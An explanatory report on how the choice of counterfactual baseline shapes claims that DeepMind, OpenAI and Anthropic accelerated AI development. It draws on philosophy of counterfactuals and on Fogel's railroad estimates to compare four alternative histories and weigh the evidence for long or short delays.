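# Choosing the counterfactual baseline when judging whether safety-motivated AI labs accelerated AI

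## The labs, the charge of acceleration, and what a baseline is

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People who believed that such AI could be extremely dangerous helped found all three, hoping to make it safer by building it themselves. Critics, many of whom share that fear, argue that the companies made dangerous systems arrive sooner. Defenders reply that somebody else would have built much the same systems at about the same time, with less care.

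Both claims rest on a guess about a world nobody can observe, in which these companies never existed or turned out differently. The people arguing often have different worlds in mind without saying so, which causes a good part of their disagreement.

In this report, a safety-motivated lab is a company founded to build advanced AI, whose founders gave the dangers of AI as a main reason for starting it. The label describes the founders' stated motive, not how carefully the lab behaves. These companies usually aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people.

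### How the three labs began

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when few academics would admit to working on AGI. Legg had discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis. Two early investors, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, also gave money to a small nonprofit that studied those dangers. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. The label "safety-motivated" fits DeepMind less well than the other two labs, since Hassabis has always presented the company mainly as a scientific project.

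Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Concern about safety was part of the pitch from the start. The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, recalls a headline from the launch about Musk founding a company to keep AI from destroying the world. The founders' emails show that they also wanted a counterweight to Google. OpenAI later wrote a charter with an unusual promise to stop competing with any safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger, according to the charter, would be a better-than-even chance that the rival succeeds within two years.

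Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei had long worried about the dangers of AI. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points to a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate in which Amodei, who did not then work in technology, discussed the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. Alexander writes that at OpenAI, Amodei led a faction that put safety first and usually lost to a faction around Brockman that put the business first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the idea behind Anthropic as a "Race to the Top", in which the company would build AI carefully and publish its safety methods, and rivals competing for staff and customers would have to match it.

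This history is decent evidence that the founders meant what they said, but it has no bearing on whether they sped AI up, because sincere people can do that too.

### The charge and the usual defence

The critics' charge is roughly that the labs proved scaling works, meaning that language models keep improving as developers add data, computing power and adjustable parameters. In the critics' view, this proof drew in money and talent that would have gone elsewhere, which set off a race. Most of the examples come from OpenAI. In 2020 its researchers, including four future founders of Anthropic, published "scaling laws" that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. That year they also described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after which Google's management declared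 an internal "code red" and investors put billions into rivals.

Alexander's 2023 essay gives perhaps the fullest argument for why this matters even if the early products hurt no one. He writes that chatbots "burn timeline". Researchers have only until superintelligence arrives to solve alignment (the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend), and he argues that each advance shortens that time. He cites the forecasting website Metaculus, where forecasters in 2022 expected superintelligence around 2043. By early 2023 they expected it in 2031, which left researchers eight years instead of twenty.

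The twelve lost years are a change in forecasts, not a measure of how much OpenAI sped up AI. A forecaster who sees ChatGPT learns that the problem was easier than it had looked, and would predict an earlier date even if OpenAI's work had not changed the true date at all. Alexander himself suspects that the forecasters overreacted.

Defenders answer in two different ways. The more common answer is that some other company would have tried scaling before long, since the underlying ideas were public and hardware was getting cheaper. This is a form of the replaceability argument familiar from career choice, which holds that an act matters less to the extent that someone else would have done the same. Defenders usually add that the other company would have cared less about safety.

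Others grant that the labs sped things up and hold that the speed was worth having. OpenAI has argued that society adapts better to a series of gradually stronger systems than to one sudden leap. Alexander reconstructs some further arguments that he thinks people in the labs believe:

- A careful company with a two-year lead should keep that lead and spend it at the end, when there are dangerous systems to study, and not at the beginning, when there are only toys.
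- Fast research now uses up the easy improvements in algorithms, so that later progress has to wait for bigger computers, which are slow to build and hard to hide.
- An early, frightening accident would leave the world more time to respond than a late one.

He doubts all of this, mainly because no lab has kept a lead. DeepMind thought it had one, but OpenAI caught up. Within months of OpenAI's language models, at least Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones. The alignment researchers Alexander had spoken to were already fully occupied with the systems of the day.

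Amodei (2026) disagrees with Alexander's researchers about how much those early years were worth. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. If he is right, the time lost before 2023 was worth little. One can take either side of this dispute without knowing how much time the labs took away. "It would have happened anyway" is a claim about that amount, and assessing it requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened.

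### Counterfactuals, baselines and acceleration

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if some past fact had been different. "Without OpenAI, Google would have released a chatbot in 2023" is one. A baseline is the imagined world with which the actual world is compared. Once the baseline is fixed, the acceleration of any milestone is a subtraction:

acceleration = baseline date − actual date

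A positive number means that the labs brought the milestone forward, and a negative one that they held it back. Take ChatGPT, released in November 2022, with two invented dates for the first comparable product in a world without OpenAI:

- If that product comes in November 2025, the acceleration is three years.
- If it comes in May 2023, the acceleration is six months.

The actual date is the same in both lines, so the whole difference comes from the imagined date. Critics and defenders tend to miss each other's point because they imagine different alternatives. When Alexander accuses OpenAI, he has in mind the world that people worried about AI hoped for in the early 2010s, in which DeepMind, as the first big AI company, goes slowly and avoids hype. Amodei defends Anthropic by comparing the risk with what it would be "if we didn't exist", which removes one company, founded in 2021, and leaves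 OpenAI, Google and the rest in place.

*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), offers a third comparison. It describes a world without any of the three labs or the early movement that worried about AI. In that world, language models reach offices in 2025 as dull business software from Google, Microsoft and some Chinese firms. Nobody talks about catastrophe, and hardly anyone spends money on safety. Large-scale training starts years late, but by 2027 it runs on that year's chips and progress is explosive.

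These three positions are compatible. OpenAI may have sped AI up by years compared with a patient DeepMind, and Anthropic may have sped it up by months compared with a race already under way. A world without any of the labs may also have been slower and worse. Defending the third claim therefore does not rebut the first.

The quiet timeline also shows that how much the labs accelerated AI can depend on the milestone. In that story, the labs bring the first very large models forward by several years, but their effect shrinks to little by the end because the late starters catch up. They catch up partly because of a hardware overhang, meaning that computing power has built up unused and progress is faster once someone tries to use it. The story is not evidence, as its author says. It is useful because the usual alternative, a world without the labs where progress stays slow throughout, is just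 as fictional, and people rarely notice that they are assuming it.

Even the evidence that everyone accepts can be read in more than one way. Alexander takes the rivals' arrival within a few months as a sign that OpenAI "moved everyone forward together". A defender could argue that, because the rivals were so close behind, OpenAI sped up progress by those few months at most. Which reading is right depends on whether the rivals were already pursuing the same approach or started because OpenAI had shown that it worked. The gap limits the acceleration only if the rivals would have moved at the same speed with no one ahead of them.

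Four baselines cover most of what people seem to mean:

1. No safety-motivated labs: DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never come into being, and ordinary technology companies develop AI for ordinary commercial reasons.
2. The same labs with different founders: companies with similar money and ambitions exist, but the people who run them give little thought to catastrophe.
3. Google holds the field alone: Google owns DeepMind, as it has since 2014, and no well-funded rival appears to hurry it.
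4. A slower field led by universities: nobody pays for enormous training runs, and academic groups with modest computing power make most of the advances.

The choice of baseline also determines which labs can be accused of acceleration. The "Google alone" baseline, for instance, still includes DeepMind, so it can only be used to judge OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Why the question is live in late 2026

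For most of the past decade, this was an argument among a few thousand people who followed AI safety closely. It became public in the autumn of 2026, when the labs began asking for the field to slow down. In September, Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, partly because AI was now speeding up AI development. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people.

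On the same day, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that he called this very substantial in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. His November essay also makes an admission that critics had long wanted, that the Race to the Top works better from the front, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". The remaining dispute is therefore over how large this effect is and whether better safety practice across the industry makes up for it.

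Amodei argues for slowing down now because he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He wants that time with today's strong models in hand, so his argument doesn't by itself imply that a lab did great harm if it brought AI forward by a year or two. If the labs moved every milestone forward equally, the interval between today's models and the dangerous ones is as long as it would have been. They shortened it only if they brought the dangerous systems forward by more than the models now available for study.

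Former staff have made some of the sharpest criticisms. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were both "gambling with our lives". Benton (2026) argued in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. Zarkesh (2026) went further in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* and doubted that the world was better off because Anthropic existed.

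In November, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and many academics and technologists signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories include Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting AI to go faster. They are unlikely to agree on whether acceleration is bad, but they could agree that Anthropic's conduct does not match its reputation. That complaint is different from the charge of acceleration and needs no baseline.

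Some critics of the labs also make points in their favor. The pseudonymous CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, considers that strategy deeply flawed and expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use for safety, but grants that Anthropic has probably made some competitors' safety practices better than they would otherwise have been. Alexander compared OpenAI to an oil company in 2023, but in *Against SURA* (2026) argues against the view that safety-minded companies must stop on their own whatever their rivals do. If the race would go on without them, Alexander wants these companies to be as far ahead as possible, so that they can use their lead for alignment research just before the most dangerous step.

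## Writing the claim down so that it can be tested

Alexander's advice to safety-minded companies turns on whether the race would go on without them. Nobody can answer that question as it stands, because it does not specify which companies disappear, when they disappear, or what their staff and investors do instead. Anyone who claims that the labs accelerated AI, or that they made no difference, has to make four choices first:

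1. what to remove from history (an organisation, its safety motive or one person)
2. the date from which to remove it (2010, 2015 or 2021)
3. what to put in its place
4. what to measure

### The four choices

Someone asking whether donors should have funded OpenAI will want to imagine a world without the whole organisation, including its products, published research and safety work. That is easy to picture and matches how critics usually talk. A critic who thinks that worrying about AI backfired has to imagine the same company without its founders' fear of catastrophe. This is harder, because that fear helped to attract early donors and staff. Someone with a job offer needs to compare worlds with and without one person, which changes history least. But colleagues may carry on much as before, so we learn little about the industry from this comparison.

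A counterfactual that starts in 2010 removes DeepMind before Google could buy it. This start date captures the most of the labs' possible influence, but it leaves sixteen years in which the imagined world can diverge from ours. Starting in December 2015 keeps DeepMind and removes OpenAI, and very probably Anthropic too, since Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Starting in 2021, when GPT-3 and the scaling laws were already public, makes the guesses firmer because much more of the actual history is kept. But it excludes most of what critics complain about, such as the earlier work on the scaling laws by Anthropic's founders.

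A realistic claim about what would have happened without a lab needs a guess at where its main people and largest sums of money would have gone. Ilya Sutskever worked at Google before he helped found OpenAI, and could have stayed there. Other founders might have started a different lab, and Elon Musk might have spent his donations on something unconnected with AI. Assuming that nothing would have replaced the lab keeps the comparison simple and usually gives a large estimate of acceleration, while assuming a near copy would have replaced it gives an estimate of almost none. Both assumptions are useful as extremes.

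Most people measure acceleration by the date of a milestone, because it bears directly on how long researchers have before dangerous systems arrive. The pace after the milestone matters more to people who, like Amodei, value extra time with strong models more than extra time with weak ones. People who think the danger comes from racing can count serious competitors, because each additional company makes an agreement to slow down harder to reach. Anthropic's defenders need to measure how carefully companies behave, for example by how long they test a model before release, because the Race to the Top is a theory about conduct. Carefulness is the hardest of the four to quantify. A lab could also bring a milestone forward while making its rivals more careful, which would give both critics and defenders evidence for their side.

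### Closest worlds and contrasts

The standard philosophical account of counterfactuals comes from David Lewis's book *Counterfactuals* (1973). Lewis ranked possible worlds, meaning all the ways the world could have been, by how closely they resemble ours. On this account, as Kment states it in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, "if p had been the case, q would have been the case" is true when q holds in all the closest worlds where p holds. So "Without OpenAI, Google would have released a chatbot in 2023" is true if Google does so in every world that lacks OpenAI and is otherwise as much like ours as possible.

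The answer then depends on what makes a world close. In 1975 the philosopher Kit Fine pointed out a problem with judging closeness by overall resemblance. Most people agree that if Richard Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world in which he presses it and a wire fails looks far more like ours than a world in ruins does. Lewis answered in 1979 by ranking kinds of similarity. Roughly, the closest worlds match ours exactly until shortly before the change, depart from it through one small, local break in the laws of nature, and then follow the ordinary laws. Approximate resemblance after that point matters little or not at all.

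This affects the usual defence of the labs, which is that Google would have built the same chatbot at about the same time if OpenAI had never existed. On Lewis's ranking, a defender has to show this from what people at Google wanted and were able to do in December 2015. The resemblance between the resulting world and the real one doesn't support the claim.

Some later facts do seem to carry over to the imagined world, however. Suppose someone refuses to bet on a coin, and the coin lands heads. Most people agree that a bet on heads would have won, which assumes that the coin lands the same way in the imagined world. Kment gives counterexamples to Lewis's weighting and proposes that a shared fact brings two worlds closer only if it has the same explanation in both. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017 for reasons that had little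 to do with OpenAI, so we can plausibly keep it in a world without OpenAI. Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023, during the code red over ChatGPT, so we can keep Bard in a world without ChatGPT only if we find another reason for Google to release it.

Neither version of the similarity account can be used to work out when a chatbot would otherwise have appeared. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers first developed similarity accounts to study the logic of counterfactuals, and attempts to use them to settle which particular counterfactuals are true have met intense criticism. Some newer accounts use explicit causal models to do this. Lewis's ranking is still a good guide to when the counterfactual should depart from actual history. It favors keeping history as it was until just before the change and reasoning forward from there.

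Jonathan Schaffer, another American philosopher, approached the matter from the side of causes. He argued in 2005 that causation relates four things, where most philosophers had assumed two. Weber and De Bal, who apply the idea to genetics and physics, quote his formula: "c rather than C* causes e rather than E*". The starred letters stand for alternatives to the cause and to the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* lists two simpler views, in which only the cause or only the effect has an alternative. A claim about AI labs needs both, as two invented examples show:

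- The founding of OpenAI, rather than its founders' staying in their old jobs, caused the first popular chatbot to appear in 2022 rather than in 2024.
- The founding of OpenAI, rather than the founding of a similar lab inside Facebook, caused the first popular chatbot to appear in 2022 rather than in 2024.

The first claim could be true and the second false given the same actual history. "OpenAI caused the chatbot boom" specifies neither alternative, so a critic and a defender can each assume the one that suits them.

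### Tests for imagined histories

Philosophers can tell us what form the claim should take. To judge whether a particular story is any good, the more practical guide comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, and Aaron Belkin, a political scientist, who proposed six tests in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, works through them in turn:

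1. Clarity: state exactly what changes and which outcome is supposed to change with it.
2. Cotenability: the principles that connect the change to the outcome must be consistent with one another and with the change itself.
3. Minimal rewrite: alter as few well-established historical facts as possible.
4. Theoretical consistency: the connecting principles must fit well-established theory.
5. Statistical consistency: they must fit well-established statistical patterns too.
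6. Projectability: the same principles should have implications that one can check against other events.

Virmajoki shows what can go wrong with the first test by imagining a morning without oatmeal. If he never went shopping, he probably has no bread either, but if his children ate the oatmeal, he has bread for breakfast. What follows from the missing oatmeal therefore depends on why it is missing. OpenAI could likewise be missing because its founders never worried about AI, or because Google persuaded the best of OpenAI's first researchers to stay at Google. Google is stronger in the second case than in the first. Virmajoki's solution is to remove the thing directly and leave everything else as it was, without asking how it would most likely have gone missing.

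Minimal rewriting favors small changes close to the event. Supposing that OpenAI's founders fell out in the autumn of 2015 requires few changes to history. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* supposes that nobody in the 2000s and 2010s worried about AI, which requires removing books, careers, friendships and donations over many years. Virmajoki doubts that the test applies everywhere, since even a far-fetched change can reveal a real cause. He accepts it as a rule of method because historians have few real cases to compare with a far-fetched world. Long scenarios also become less likely with each added step. A chain of four steps, each 80 percent likely given the one before, has only a 41 percent chance of holding to the end, and most readers of a well-told scenario would estimate a higher chance.

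The last test is perhaps the most useful for AI. Critics often assume that a company hurries when a rival gets close. If so, good release records should show that companies shorten their safety testing after a competitor's launch, including in cases that have nothing to do with OpenAI or Anthropic.

### American growth without railroads

The most famous attempt to put a number on such a claim comes from economic history. Around 1960, many historians believed that the United States could not have grown as it did in the nineteenth century without railroads. Robert Fogel worked out how much poorer the country would have been in 1890 without them. *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* (Fogel, 1962) defined the "social saving" of the railroads as the extra cost of shipping the same goods between the same places without them.

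Fogel argued that railroads could take a lot of traffic away from boats without being vital to the economy. He imagined a Chicago wheat shipper who makes nine cents on a bushel and can save two cents by switching to rail. Switching raises his profit by 22 percent, which is a strong incentive to move all the wheat by rail, yet the country as a whole saves only $3.3 million a year. Similarly, every large AI company now trains enormous models, which is good evidence that scaling works but poor evidence about how long they would have taken to adopt it without OpenAI.

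Fogel's estimate of the loss without railroads depended heavily on what he assumed would replace them. Carrying a ton one mile cost about 25 cents by wagon and less than a cent by rail. He estimated that 12.7 million tons of corn and wheat travelled an average of 900 miles from the Midwest to the East and South, so using wagons would have added about $2.9 billion to the cost of shipping. With livestock and the upkeep of roads included, the loss came to more than a third of the national income of 1890. But all the big Midwestern grain and meat markets lay on navigable water, as did most of the cities they supplied. If boats could carry this long-distance trade, Fogel put the loss at about 1 percent of national income, even after allowing for costs such as those of slower travel and of ice that closed many routes for five months of the year.

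For his 1964 book, Fogel added the short trips from farms to market, where the alternative to rail was often a wagon. He also studied detailed maps to design new canals, and concluded that 37 more, some 5,000 miles in all, would have paid their way in a country without railroads (Leunig 2010, *Social savings*). His final estimate was that railroads saved at most 4.7 percent of national income on all freight. For farm goods alone the figure was 2.7 percent, which Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, break down into 0.6 percent for long-distance trade and 2.1 percent for local trade.

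Fogel meant these figures as upper bounds, because he kept every shipment as it was in 1890, although farmers and merchants without railroads would have moved or sold different things. Boyd and Walton objected that people travel less when travel costs more, and allowing for this cut the estimated saving on passenger trips by 45 percent. Fogel later accepted the point. Paul David argued that the figures were too low, since cheap transport let other industries grow larger and more efficient, and that the true benefit could be ten times the social saving. Leunig considers this argument right in principle but notes that David named no such industries.

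Later economists measured effects that Fogel had left out. Donaldson and Hornbeck used the value of farmland to estimate the loss from having no railroads at 3.4 percent of national income, close to Fogel's figure. *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) also accounted for the many American factories that produced less than was worthwhile, for instance because their owners could not borrow enough. When such factories shrink, the country loses more in output than it saves in costs. That loss depends heavily on how many people would have lived in a United States without railroads.

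| Estimate | What the economists assumed | Yearly loss in 1890, as a share of national income |
|---|---|---|
| Fogel | Only wagons replace long-distance railroads | More than a third |
| Fogel | Wagons and boats, farm goods only | At most 2.7% |
| Fogel | Wagons and boats, all freight | At most 4.7% |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck | Loss measured by the value of farmland | 3.4% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | Population stays the same | 5.5% |
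| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | Population falls until workers are as well off as before | 26.7% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | As above, with Fogel's extra canals | 23.5% |

Hornbeck and Rotemberg's figures exclude the direct saving on transport, so they are in addition to Fogel's. The 26.7 percent case requires the population to be about two-thirds smaller. Hornbeck and Rotemberg think the truth lies between their two extremes. If the country had lost only its immigrants and their American-born white children, a third of the population, the loss would have been 14 percent.

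The date when the counterfactual starts also matters. Hornbeck and Rotemberg considered cases that kept the early railroads and removed only the later ones. If building had stopped in 1850, the loss in 1890 would have been 22.3 percent, compared with 15.6 percent if it had stopped in 1860, 9.9 percent in 1870 and only 2.6 percent in 1880. Similarly, comparisons that start in 2021 tend to make Anthropic's effect look small because they keep everything OpenAI and Google had done by then.

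Even the effect of Fogel's canals remains in dispute. Fogel thought they would recover 30 percent of the loss on local farm trade. Donaldson and Hornbeck found that they would recover only 13 percent of the loss in land value, and Hornbeck and Rotemberg found 12 percent for the loss they measured. In *Reassessing Railroads and Growth*, Swisher models transport companies that build whichever canals would be profitable, instead of taking Fogel's canals as given. His approach is closer to what a defender of the labs must do, which is to show that someone at Google had a reason to build a chatbot, as well as that Google could have built one.

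The philosopher Jon Elster raised a different objection, which Tetlock and Belkin use to explain cotenability. Fogel had suggested that without railroads, Americans would have invented motor vehicles sooner. Elster replied that a theory of invention strong enough to imply cars fifty years earlier should also imply that somebody would have invented the railroad. The common defence of the labs, that public ideas and cheap chips guaranteed somebody would scale up language models, has the same problem. Perhaps those conditions, together with rich people's fear of Google, also guaranteed that somebody would found OpenAI. Virmajoki would answer that we may remove OpenAI and keep the theory, as a physicist may ask what happens to a car at a lower speed without explaining why the driver slowed down. That seems right for measuring OpenAI's effect. Still, a defender who relies on such a strong principle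 should expect it to imply a second OpenAI just as much as it implies that Google would have scaled up language models.

Leunig considers the explicit counterfactual the most appealing feature of good work of this kind. A reader who disagrees with Fogel can identify the part they dispute, whether that is the canals, the fixed shipments or the assumption that boats could have carried far more freight at 1890 rates. After sixty years of argument, researchers still haven't agreed on one figure, but they have learned which assumptions change it. People arguing about AI labs have hardly begun to identify the assumptions that matter in their case.

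### Different questions and rival answers

Two people who give different figures may have removed different things, or they may have removed the same thing and disagree about what follows. The railroad estimates include both cases. The estimated loss is 2.6 percent if construction stops in 1880 and 26.7 percent if there are no railroads at all. Both figures can be correct because they are for different scenarios. The figures of 5.5 and 26.7 percent are both for a country that never had railroads, so if they are forecasts of what would have happened, at most one can be right.

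The same holds for the four baselines. "No safety-motivated labs" removes three companies, while "the same labs with different founders" removes only a motive, so a verdict on the first doesn't commit anyone to a verdict on the second. "Google alone" is a different removal again, because it keeps DeepMind. "A slower field led by universities" is mostly a forecast. Two people can imagine the same world, with all three labs removed in 2010, and disagree about what happens next. One expects ordinary technology companies to build large models for profit, while the other expects nobody to pay for such models and universities to lead.

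When people disagree because they have removed different things, they can resolve the disagreement by asking what the comparison is for. A donor deciding in 2015 whether to fund OpenAI needed to consider a world without OpenAI but with DeepMind, because the donor could no longer affect whether DeepMind existed. When people have removed the same thing but disagree about what follows, they need evidence, such as budgets, hiring plans, chip prices and what managers at Google wrote to each other before ChatGPT. It makes sense to average forecasts, weighted by their probability, only in this second case. Forecasts about removing one lab shouldn't be averaged with forecasts about removing several at once, because those are different questions.

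Assumptions and forecasts are easy to confuse because they can use the same words. "Suppose Google had had the field to itself" is an assumption that sets up a question, so nobody can refute it. "Without OpenAI, Google would have had the field to itself" is a forecast, and it is false if Facebook or some other rich company would have stepped in. Economists can assume a fixed population to isolate one effect of the railroads, but if they claim that the population really would have stayed the same, they need to argue for it.

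### "Anthropic accelerated the race"

This sentence could mean many things. Here are three claims a critic might have in mind, with all four choices specified for each. The thresholds are arbitrary, but a claim without one can't be shown to be wrong.

1. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI in 2021 and nobody had started a similar company, the first AI system able to finish software tasks that take a skilled person a full day would have arrived at least six months later than it did.
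2. If the founders had left OpenAI in 2021 for a nonprofit that studied safety and built no large models, OpenAI would have left at least a quarter more time, on average, between its major releases from March 2023, when Anthropic released its first Claude model, to November 2026.
3. If equally able founders with the same money had started the same company in 2021 without any fear of catastrophe, one fewer company would have had a model as good as the original GPT-4 by the end of 2024.

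The first claim is about how a date would have changed if an organisation had not existed. It would fail if OpenAI would have moved faster with those people than it did without them, and the acceleration could even be negative. To test it, we would want to know whether OpenAI was short of researchers or mainly of chips in those years.

The second claim also imagines a world without Anthropic, but in this one the founders work elsewhere, and the outcome to compare is how often companies release models. The best evidence would be OpenAI's internal schedules, especially any record of managers bringing a launch forward because of something Anthropic had done. This claim could be true even if the first is false, since companies can release models more often without reaching a given level of ability much sooner.

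The third claim compares Anthropic with the same company without its safety motive. It assumes that Anthropic's reputation for caution attracted researchers who would have refused to work for an ordinary AI company, and that Anthropic could not have caught up so quickly without them. Anthropic's early employees are the people to ask, because they know what other offers they had and whether they would have joined a company that never mentioned the dangers of AI.

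## Baseline one: no safety-motivated labs

In this baseline, nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and companies such as Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Baidu still develop AI for commercial reasons. The people who would have run the three labs still exist, and most would probably have worked on AI anyway, at universities or large companies. The writers and academics who first warned about AI also exist, but they have no safety-motivated lab to support or join.

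Online guesses about how much later powerful AI would arrive in roughly this kind of world range from six months to more than a decade. People who guess low think cheap chips and public research made large language models nearly inevitable, while people who guess high point out how few companies were willing to pay for such models.

### The case for a long delay

Remmelt Ellen, who helps organise AI Safety Camp, a training programme for safety researchers, has written one of the most detailed arguments that the delay would have been long. The essay is about Anthropic's founders, who Ellen says did much of the damage before Anthropic existed, through their work on scaling at OpenAI. Most of its history comes from a book on OpenAI by the journalist Karen Hao.

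Dario Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. His interest in language models came partly from safety research. His group was developing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, and he wanted a model strong enough to discuss human values with. In April 2019, OpenAI researchers showed an enlarged GPT-2 to Bill Gates, the last person at Microsoft holding out against an investment. Gates wanted a system that could read books and answer questions about them, and the demonstration swayed him just enough for the investment to go ahead. Microsoft invested $1 billion and supplied a supercomputer with ten thousand of Nvidia's most powerful chips. Amodei wanted to use all of them to train one model. At the time, researchers considered a training run large if it used a few dozen chips. Some of his colleagues preferred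 to scale up gradually.

Ellen argues that without this group, Microsoft might not have invested and OpenAI might have run short of computing power. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by "at least a few years", so without OpenAI the first such product would have come in 2025 or later.

The behavior of other companies is better evidence than this guess. According to Hao, after OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, researchers at Google and Facebook asked for resources to build something similar, but their bosses were not interested. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, urged his staff to pool their computing power for one giant model, but Google's leaders held back until ChatGPT frightened them. Chinese companies treated large language models as one project among many. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China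 could have raised $1 billion without explaining clearly what the technology would be good for. Hao concludes that even in Silicon Valley, nobody else spent on that scale until ChatGPT had shown there was a market.

These companies had seen a working example and still declined to pay, so they are unlikely to have paid sooner without one. This suggests that no ordinary company would have made a well-funded attempt before 2023. It doesn't show how long their reluctance would have lasted. Training a model like GPT-3 got cheaper every year, and a project that needed a chief executive's approval in 2020 would eventually have fitted into one team's budget.

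An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied beneath the essay that many of its factual claims are wrong and that Hao is not a reliable source on the company, but gave few details. Ellen's case against Amodei's group in particular also has a gap, because OpenAI might have built GPT-3 without Amodei, perhaps a year or two later. In Hao's own account, Sutskever was keen to scale up transformers and Sam Altman wanted to be as ambitious as possible. This objection doesn't apply when the baseline removes all of OpenAI.

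Critics make a similar argument about reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released an early version of the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. Many researchers had already been tinkering with using reinforcement learning to improve a model's chains of thought, the method behind o1. The critics say other companies would not have invested heavily in this method without OpenAI's striking demonstration. One critic thinks AGI could arrive five to ten years later if all three labs stopped work, because everyone else is either following them or pursuing dead ends.

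The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to o1, in January 2025, only four months after o1. That is very little time to start from nothing, so DeepSeek probably already had most of what it needed. The o1 example is decent evidence that without OpenAI the first reasoning model would have come no earlier than 2025, but the estimate of a five-to-ten-year delay depends on the much stronger assumption that nobody else would have tried in earnest. That estimate is also for a world in which the labs stopped after publishing most of their methods, so anyone who accepts it should expect an even longer delay if the labs had never existed.

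### The case that others would have scaled anyway

The idea that larger models do better did not depend on the three labs. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how the errors of neural networks fall as the training data grows. They worked at Baidu, and tested networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech. In each area the error roughly followed a power law:

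error ≈ a × (amount of data)^(−b)

The constants a and b differ from task to task. For any one task, each tenfold increase in data cuts the error by the same proportion, so a company can estimate how far extra data will reduce the error before paying for it. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not seem to make it steeper, which implied that a company could not rely on better designs alone.

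OpenAI published its own scaling laws in January 2020, more than two years after the Baidu result, which had already attracted some attention. A March 2018 blog summary with the same title, *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically*, called it wonderful work that could affect companies' strategies. Researchers at Bell Labs had fitted related curves as early as 1993, because training a single network on 60,000 examples could take them three weeks and they wanted to predict the outcome from smaller runs.

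This evidence supports dating the knowledge early, to 2017 at the latest, but gives much less support for dating the spending early. Nobody trained a giant model because of the 1993 curves, and Hao describes Baidu, which had the modern result first, as one of the companies that treated GPT-3 as an addition to their other projects.

There is also some evidence that ordinary companies were spending on large models. In 2017 Google researchers built language models with up to 137 billion parameters, although only a small part of the network was active for any one word. Nvidia trained a more conventional model with 8.3 billion parameters in 2019. Google trained one with 11 billion that year, and Microsoft trained one with 17 billion in February 2020. These last three models came after GPT-2, and Microsoft was by then OpenAI's main investor, so they are not fully independent of the safety-motivated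 labs. They still make it likely that ordinary companies would have had models of about ten billion parameters by 2021 or 2022. Google also had chatbots that it chose not to release. The long delays that critics suggest therefore depend mainly on how soon someone would have gone from ten billion parameters to hundreds of billions and released the result to the public.

Paul Christiano, who led much of the RLHF work at OpenAI, argues in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that people greatly overestimate the effect of single events. He thinks ChatGPT had such a large effect because language models were much better than most people realised, and that the public would have found this out "sooner or later", probably when GPT-4 came out. He also notes that the transformer came from ordinary researchers working on language at Google. Alec Radford at OpenAI developed generative pretraining,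 in which a model first learns to predict text, for reasons unconnected with safety.

A critic replied that ChatGPT had drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. The critic guessed that total investment in AI was between $200 billion and $500 billion in 2023, which would mean ChatGPT added 2 to 5 percent. Christiano estimated that an increase of this size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed it by one to four weeks. The critic thought the extra money was aimed at AGI more directly than most AI investment and should count for three to five times as much, which would raise the one or two weeks to between three and ten.

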